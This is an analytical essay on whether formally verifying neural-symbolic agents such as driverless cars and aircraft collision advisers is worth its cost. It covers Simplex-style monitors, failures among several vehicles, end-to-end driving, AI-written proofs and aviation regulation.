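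Learned components often fail together, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or sensors to reduce shared faults. It applies the Simplex idea to perception and lets the learned and safe parts cooperate. Cooperation may prevent needless interventions, but errors can also spread from one part to the other. *Certifiable State Integrity* lists other things the parts may share, including power, processors, memory and timing, and says a safety case must cover all of them.

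Stopping can also be the wrong response. Suppose a car at 30 metres per second (67 mph) detects a false obstacle and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A lorry 30 metres behind, at the same speed, starts braking one second later at 5 metres per second squared. The lorry hits the car 3.7 seconds after the car began to brake, when the lorry is going about 12 metres per second faster than the car. The lorry was following too closely, but a fallback for real roads has to allow for drivers who do that. An aircraft cannot stop in flight. The driverless cars that stopped during San Francisco's blackout blocked ambulances and fire crews.

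### Two cars at a junction

Suppose car A is crossing a junction at 5 metres per second and needs one more second to clear car B's lane. Car B is 24 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second, so it will arrive in 1.6 seconds. B's monitor lets B continue because A will have cleared the lane by then.

At that moment, A's monitor detects a cyclist and applies the brakes. With the same delay and braking rate as in the earlier example, A stops after 4 metres, one metre short of clearing the lane. B would need 27 metres to stop, even if its monitor reacted immediately. B hits A at about 5.5 metres per second, or 12 mph.

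The fallbacks in cars A and B each work under their own assumptions. A's designers assumed that a stopped car is safe, and B's assumed that a car crossing the junction keeps moving, so B can hit A if A stops in the junction. The designers could avoid this crash by making B slow down whenever another car might stop in its way.

But caution can leave both cars waiting. Suppose each monitor refuses to let its car enter while another car is at the junction. If the cars arrive together, both stop and neither moves again. The result depends on the rule for choosing who goes first:

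| Rule | Two cars on crossing roads | Four cars, one from each direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait until every other car has gone | both wait forever | all wait forever |
| Start after three seconds | both start together, brake and start again | all do the same |
| Give way to the car on the right | one goes first | all wait, because each has a car on its right |
| Lowest serial number goes first | one goes first | they cross one at a time |

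The give-way rule also works for three cars, because one of them has an empty road on its right. An engineer who tested only two and three cars might reasonably conclude the rule was fine. The serial-number rule works for four cars, but only if the cars can reliably exchange numbers and agree on which of them are waiting.

A model checker can find these failures quickly, since the rules are short and contain no neural networks. But it has to examine the cars together, because proving separately that each car's fallback is safe would not have revealed either the crash or the endless wait.

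### End-to-end driving

Contracts between perception and decision need a boundary between the two, and that boundary may be disappearing. In an end-to-end system, a neural network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies moving toward such systems.

They have good engineering reasons. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the company's older modular design was easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A fixed interface can also discard useful information. For example, the entry "pedestrian, 12 metres" omits that the person is looking at a phone. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, similarly told Understanding AI that nobody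 can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, is sceptical of adding hard rules. In Sequoia Capital's late-2025 interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall said that combining a rule-based system with a learned one can often bring "the worst of both worlds". But Kendall also said developers can't just add data and hope that hallucinations go away, and that the design has to support a safety case. Understanding AI reported that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but could not find out how it works.

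Waymo trains its driving model end to end, but the model also outputs an explicit list of objects and road features. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), this list supplements the rich learned data passed between the model's parts and helps a separate layer validate each planned path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that layer "non-negotiable". Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in this claim, because its rivals would have to meet the same standard.

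Other companies also combine the two approaches. NVIDIA supplies Mercedes-Benz with an end-to-end driving system that runs beside a classical safety system. At a Japanese industry event in September 2026, NVIDIA described a layer that chooses in real time between paths from a classical system and a learned one. A PwC consultant at the same event said that combining rules with end-to-end learning is the mainstream development approach, according to Nikkei Business Special's report *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit 2026*.

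On this evidence, programmed rules are being used less for driving but are still used for some of the checking. This narrows the first premise, since agents whose every action follows programmed rules may become rarer on the roads while learned drivers with some kind of independent check become more common.

The check may not be simple either. Waymo's validation layer, which the company describes as "AI-based", enforces physical limits and traffic laws but uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Simplex depends on a monitor that engineers can prove correct, so a learned monitor brings back the problem Simplex was meant to avoid.

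Supporters of explicit interfaces reply that safety is a reason to keep them. Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026), in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, argue that end-to-end robot models give engineers few ways to state or later audit what a robot must not do. In their example, a robot fastens a small screw into aluminium. Its planner looks up the maximum torque for that thread and metal, 0.6 newton-metres, and the robot stops tightening if resistance rises too quickly. An auditor can read that limit, whereas an end-to-end model might have learned a similar one without recording it anywhere. The paper is a proposal and reports no tests.

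The reply shows why explicit interfaces are useful, but not that companies will keep them. That depends on whether regulators or customers insist on them. Grosvenor and colleagues find that guidance and research in aviation and spaceflight consistently put learned components behind an independently designed monitor, although some of this guidance is in roadmaps and unfinished standards. Companies therefore seem more likely to keep explicit interfaces in aircraft than in cars.

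### Which tools are still worth building

For a single car that can stop safely, a proved monitor and fallback remove much of the need to verify the driving network, so a faster version of VenMAS would add little. Better tools for calculating recoverable regions would help more, because they would let the monitor intervene less often without intervening too late. Network verifiers would still be useful for small perception networks and learned monitors, whose contracts the rest of the safety argument relies on.

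For groups of vehicles, tools need to check the fallbacks together. If contracts can stand in for the networks, older model checkers for programmed agents may be enough, which weakens the fourth premise. Those checkers would still need to handle real-valued speeds and distances, and ideally any number of vehicles. The Imperial group's method handles groups of any size, but it requires identical agents, so it would not yet cover the serial-number rule at the junction.

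The case for verifying the network itself is strongest when the network is part of the last safeguard. A collision adviser such as VerticalCAS acts when two aircraft are already in danger of colliding, and there may be no simpler system to take over from it. If both aircraft carry an adviser, the two fallbacks could conflict, and both contain neural networks.

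## What verification costs and what could repay it

Even if a collision adviser has no simpler system backing it up, verifying it is a poor use of money if the same money would prevent more deaths elsewhere. The fifth premise, that the guarantees are worth their cost, therefore depends on prices. The best-known prices date from when experts wrote every proof by hand. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved properties of widely used software within weeks, so the old prices are now a poor guide for programmed code, though much less has changed for neural networks.

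### Where the money goes

Verification involves several kinds of work, and some of them recur far more often than others.

| Cost | In the VerticalCAS study | When it recurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building tools | developing VenMAS and the theory behind it | rarely, apart from upkeep |
| Modelling | choosing the equations of motion and the accelerations open to a pilot | for each new type of system |
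| Specification | deciding that "safe" means more than 100 feet apart | when requirements change |
| Proof labour | almost none, because a solver does the searching | for each property, if people write the proofs |
| Computing | up to an hour for each question | at every check |
| Repetition | checking again after retraining an adviser | at every update |

The usual benchmark for proof by hand is the operating-system kernel seL4. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reported that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while proving that its 8,700 lines of C matched their specification took about 20. Nine of those went into general tools and libraries and 11 into this kernel's proof, which ran to about 200,000 lines. The team expected verifying a similar kernel to take only six person-years, because the tools already existed. At an assumed $200,000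 per person-year, the original proof cost about $4 million, or $460 per line of code, and a second one would cost about $140 per line.

Changing the kernel also took a lot of work. The team added one feature that increased the code by less than 5% but broke assumptions throughout the proof, which took about a person-year to repair. Most changes do less damage, but a company that made ten changes as disruptive as this one each year would need about ten experts just to keep its proof up to date. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that verification by people has been impractical partly because they must redo much of the work when requirements change.

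Network verifiers have a different pattern of costs. Once an engineer has written down the property to check, rechecking a retrained network takes only computing time. Suppose a verifier examines a million cases a second on a graphics processor that rents for $3 an hour. If it has to try every on/off combination of 30 undecided ReLUs, the check takes 18 minutes and costs about 90 cents. With 60 undecided ReLUs, it takes more than 36,000 years and costs about $960 million. Real verifiers skip most of the combinations, but their computing costs still tend to be either minor or prohibitive.

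### Proofs written by AI

Programmers often look for crashes by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes open-source libraries using small test programs that pass each input to the library. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a company that builds verification tools, used the AI model Claude to turn such tests into proofs.

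A fuzz test shows only that a program did not fail on the inputs tried. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that researchers instead asked Claude to prove that a program would exit normally for every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, whose small trusted core checked them. The work covered 239 test programs for 123 libraries and took a few weeks.

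Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, 900 times the length of seL4's. A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of 600,000 lines, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Nobody needs to read the proofs, because Rocq checks every step.

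OpenNET reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. OSS-Fuzz had been running some of the fuzz tests for years, but trying to prove the same properties revealed failures that the tests had not found.

According to EconoTimes, the guarantee covers only the chosen test programs and assumes a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a model of how Linux and a RISC-V processor behave. Claude could not prove the property for some programs, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those as well. Most personal computers and servers don't have RISC-V processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for the x86 design, which is much more common but harder to model. That project used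 AI models guided by human experts, and the two companies behind it believe it is the first published proof to cover an ordinary x86 Linux program from start to finish.

Google DeepMind proved a more ambitious kind of property in November 2026. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified security properties of the code that encrypts messages in Signal. One of these is forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals a user's current keys still can't read older messages. The work has a clear division of labour:

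1. An AI agent writes the specification in Lean, with guidance from people.
2. A separate formal model defines what each instruction of a 64-bit ARM processor does.
3. A team of AI agents writes the proofs without supervision.
4. Lean's trusted core accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved specification.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor model, which Lean can't check against anything, so people have to judge whether they are right. Those 26,000 lines are three times the length of seL4's source code, although other projects can reuse the processor model. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs apply to a small program for one-to-one messaging, not to Signal's whole library.

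Both projects analysed compiled code, the instructions a processor actually runs. This reduces the work of modelling, because every programming language compiles to the same few instruction sets. It also means that a compiler bug cannot invalidate the proof.

### How much labour AI saves

Theorem's AI system translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook on program logic from Rocq to Lean and verified the translation. This took about two person-days of human effort, and Theorem estimates that doing it by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years, or about 350 times as long. The same ratio would reduce the 11 person-years of kernel-specific work on seL4 to about eight working days. That is probably too optimistic, since a translator starts with a finished text, whereas the seL4 team had to work out what to prove. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an AI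 agent that finished a proof about a compiler in about 96 hours, where a comparable proof had taken months by hand. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, largely on its own.

Computing takes up some of the savings. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. If a line of proof takes 15 tokens and a million tokens cost $25, writing out 180 million lines once would cost about $68,000. But agents also make plans, read error messages and abandon failed attempts. If they used 50 tokens for every one that survived, the bill would be about $3.4 million, or $14,000 for each of the 239 programs. These prices are only illustrative, but even a bill many times higher would compare well with the cost of employing experts to write 180 million lines, which nobody would have attempted.

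### What people still have to decide

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions become the bottleneck. The two large projects of 2026 fit this view, because much of that work had already been done. The maintainers of the open-source libraries had written the fuzz tests, and nearly everyone agrees that a library should not crash. Cryptographers had spent years defining forward secrecy.

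AI can help to write specifications too, but the evidence is mixed. ScienceToStartup summarises a test in which Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of a set of programming problems, though a stricter automatic comparison accepted only 81.3%. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents, found that AI translations from ordinary language into formal language usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning, so verification based on them may give false assurance. These findings are compatible, since a programming exercise states exactly what the program should do, unlike a request to "drive safely past the school".

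A person also has to review whatever the proof assistant accepts without checking. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been leading a human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, checked Claude's version. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, then inspected the hundred or so it found. The theorem fits on one line, and every mathematician knows what it means. For an aircraft, a person would have to review the whole model of the aircraft, the pilots and the air.

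Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks the review problem will get worse because there will be too many proofs to review. People trusted seL4 partly because other researchers had examined its specification and built on it, yet it still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far more than reviewers can examine. A failing test is easier to judge because it leaves a bug report that anyone can reproduce.

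AI agents would save more work on some parts of verifying a neural-symbolic agent than on others. They could probably prove that the compiled code for VerticalCAS follows the pilot's rule and the height equations. They could also reduce the work of building the tools, for example by writing a new version of VenMAS with a machine-checked proof that its translation is exact. The proof would also remove a source of error, since researchers have found bugs in ESBMC and in Vehicle's queries.

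The network is harder because its weights lack the comments and intended structure that an AI system can exploit in ordinary code. A language model might suggest an invariant or a better order for splitting the cases, and a checker could confirm the result. Some networks may also have proof shortcuts that nobody has noticed. But more skilful proof-writing does not remove the exponential worst case, and a proof with 10¹⁸ separate cases would be too long to write or check.

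Cheaper AI labour also helps the alternatives. According to Tolmach and Klaus, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a model to describe a piece of software in formal language. With a couple of short prompts, it produced 16 sets of bug fixes, without any claim to have verified the whole program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own rules without crashing, and finds that the simplest methods worked best. The no-crash proofs would miss many of these bugs. Proved monitors and fallbacks should become cheaper too, because they are short ordinary programs. If AI halves the cost of verifying a network but cuts the cost of a good monitor by nine-tenths, an engineer has more reason than before to buy the monitor.

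### When the investment breaks even

A proof does not make a safe system any safer. Verification reduces failures when it finds a flaw that engineers then fix, or when it leads them to reject a design they would otherwise have used. The investment pays for itself if

N × Δp × L > T + N × c.

Here N is the number of systems in service, Δp is the reduction in each system's chance of failing during its working life, L is the loss from one failure, T is the cost of the tools, and c is the remaining cost per system. Vehicles in a fleet usually run the same software, so c is each vehicle's share of the cost of modelling, specification and repeated checks.

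Dividing both sides by N gives Δp × L > T/N + c. In a very large fleet the tools cost almost nothing per vehicle, but verification still loses money if c is larger than Δp × L.

The next table applies the rule to four imaginary cases, using illustrative inputs. Each aircraft flies 60,000 hours, and flaws in the aircraft's advisers cause one collision per billion flight hours. Each car drives 300,000 miles, and the cars cause deaths at a tenth of the rate of human drivers. Three in every hundred warehouse robots have a costly accident.

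| | Aircraft advisers | Small fleet of cars | Large fleet of cars | Warehouse robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems in service | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Loss per failure | $2 billion | $15 million | $15 million | $50,000 |
| Cost of tools | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Other cost per system | $2,000 | $500 | $500 | $100 |
| Total cost | $70 million | $51.5 million | $550 million | $60 million |
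| Failures expected without verification | 0.6 | 1 | 327 | 3,000 |
| Failures to prevent to break even | 0.035 | 3.4 | 37 | 1,200 |
| Share of failures to prevent | 6% | more than all | 11% | 40% |

For the aircraft, verification is worth its cost if it has even a 3.5% chance of preventing one collision over the life of the fleet. For the small fleet of cars, even a perfect verifier would lose money, because it could prevent only about one death. The car company could justify the cost if it expected to have a million cars or could share the tools with other companies.

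Plausible errors in most of the inputs change the result only modestly. In the aircraft case, doubling the cost of the tools raises the required share from 6% to 10%, and so does halving the number of aircraft. But if flawed advisers caused one collision per 100 million hours, verification would have to prevent only 0.6% of them, and if they caused one per 10 billion hours, it would have to prevent 58%. A company can estimate its tool budget and fleet size to within a factor of two or three, but testing can't measure failure rates this low in any practical time. The result therefore depends mainly on Δp, the input people know least about.

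Δp also depends on what share of failures the model can represent. Suppose 80% of the collisions would involve something outside the model, such as a broken altimeter or a pilot who ignores the advice. A perfect proof could then prevent at most 20% of them, which is still well above the 6% needed. With cars, the share outside the model is likely to be larger, since so much depends on recognising people and guessing what they will do. If it were 95%, a perfect proof could prevent at most 5% of collisions, which is less than the 11% needed.

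If verification passes this test, the company should still compare it with other uses of the money. Suppose that verification would prevent 10% of the expected collisions. That is worth $120 million, well above the $70 million cost. But if better simulation and a second altitude sensor would prevent 15% for the same price, the company should buy those first. They might also prevent half of the collisions that verification would have prevented. Verification would then be worth only $60 million, which is less than it costs.

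This is the strongest economic objection to the fifth premise. A supporter can reply that verification and testing may find mostly different failures, as the fuzzing results suggest. But those results concern ordinary software. For neural networks, SuperSimple's results in the 2026 competition suggest that simple searches already find many of the failures that matter.

AI-written proofs can reduce the cost of verification only so far. If half of the $70 million is for proof labour and tool programming, and AI cuts that half by 99%, the required share falls from 6% to 3%. Further progress in writing proofs would then save almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining cost would be for modelling, specification and tests of perception.

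### Who pays and who gains

Suppose ten manufacturers would each gain $15 million from a tool that costs $50 million to build. Together they would gain $150 million, but none would build it alone, and each would prefer to wait for somebody else to pay. An open-source verifier is close to what economists call a public good, which anyone can use without reducing the benefit to others.

Shared software has similar economics. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which describes a planned series of eight-week verification projects, favours foundational software such as operating systems, browsers and compilers because hardening one component protects thousands of systems that rely on it. It also suggests verifying the proof checkers themselves. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a working example, in which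 Amazon engineers, academic tool-builders and volunteers have been verifying the library that nearly every Rust program uses. Thousands of their proofs run again automatically when the code changes, so each round of rechecking serves everyone who depends on the library.

Private investors now see a market as well. The start-up &Truth raised $70 million in October 2026 to build tools that check ordinary code, and it plans to release its basic libraries as open source (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*). Such libraries could help verify the programmed part of a neural-symbolic agent. Investors have less reason to fund tools that analyse several neural networks acting together, because few companies would buy them yet.

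Governments have paid for most of that work. In 2022 DARPA announced Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), a successor in spirit to Assured Autonomy that aimed to combine learned and symbolic components in ways that are easier to trust. CLARA followed in 2026. In Britain, ARIA allotted £59 million to Safeguarded AI, whose applications work has since moved mainly to cybersecurity. So both public and private money is moving towards ordinary software, where specifications are clearer and proofs have become cheap to produce. That is reasonable for the funders, but it leaves fewer sponsors for questions like the one about two aircraft.

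A company may also not bear the full loss from its failures. In the San Francisco blackout, the people waiting for ambulances and fire crews bore much of the risk. If the company with a million cars paid only a third of the $15 million loss from each death, verification would have to prevent 34% of deaths, instead of 11%, to be worthwhile for the company. Liability law, insurance and regulation can make the company pay for more of the harm.

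### What aviation regulators accept

Regulators also influence whether anyone uses the tools. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists three obstacles to verification: suitable tools may not exist, using them may cost too much, and people may not adopt the verified code. According to the paper, AI should reduce the cost of specifications and proofs, but organisational inertia may last for some time. In aviation, a manufacturer needs official approval for its software, so a proof is worth more if the regulator accepts it as evidence.

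For programmed code, regulators already accept formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. Aircraft software normally follows the DO-178C standard, which requires reviews and extensive tests. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets manufacturers replace some of these with formal analysis if they justify that the method is sound. Airbus had already replaced some of the A380's tests with proofs about individual functions. The savings on testing count as another benefit in the break-even rule. If proofs saved $20 million of testing in the aircraft example, they would need only a 2.5% chance of preventing a collision to break even, instead of 3.5%.

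Neural networks fit DO-178C badly. The standard calls for engineers to trace each piece of code to a requirement and to run tests that exercise all of the code. The code that runs a network is mostly loops that multiply and add, so a handful of inputs can exercise all of it. The network's behavior depends almost entirely on its weights, which engineers can't individually trace to requirements.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing another approach, learning assurance, which calls for evidence about the training data, the training process and how well the network performs on new inputs. Its March 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. In a 2023 report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods could supply some of this evidence. In November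 2025, EASA proposed in NPA 2025-07 to begin turning its guidance into formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

SAE and EUROCAE, which publish technical standards for aviation, have been writing a matching industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. It covers networks that are trained beforehand and do not keep learning in flight. This suits current verifiers, because a proof about one set of weights does not apply to the next.

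A manufacturer can't yet count on a proof about a network to replace tests, so it has to budget for both. Even if regulators let proofs replace many tests, they would still need tests of perception to learn how often the camera's network misses a runway or another aircraft. The savings would be greatest for a component like VerticalCAS, whose inputs are a few physical quantities and whose required behaviour engineers can write down.
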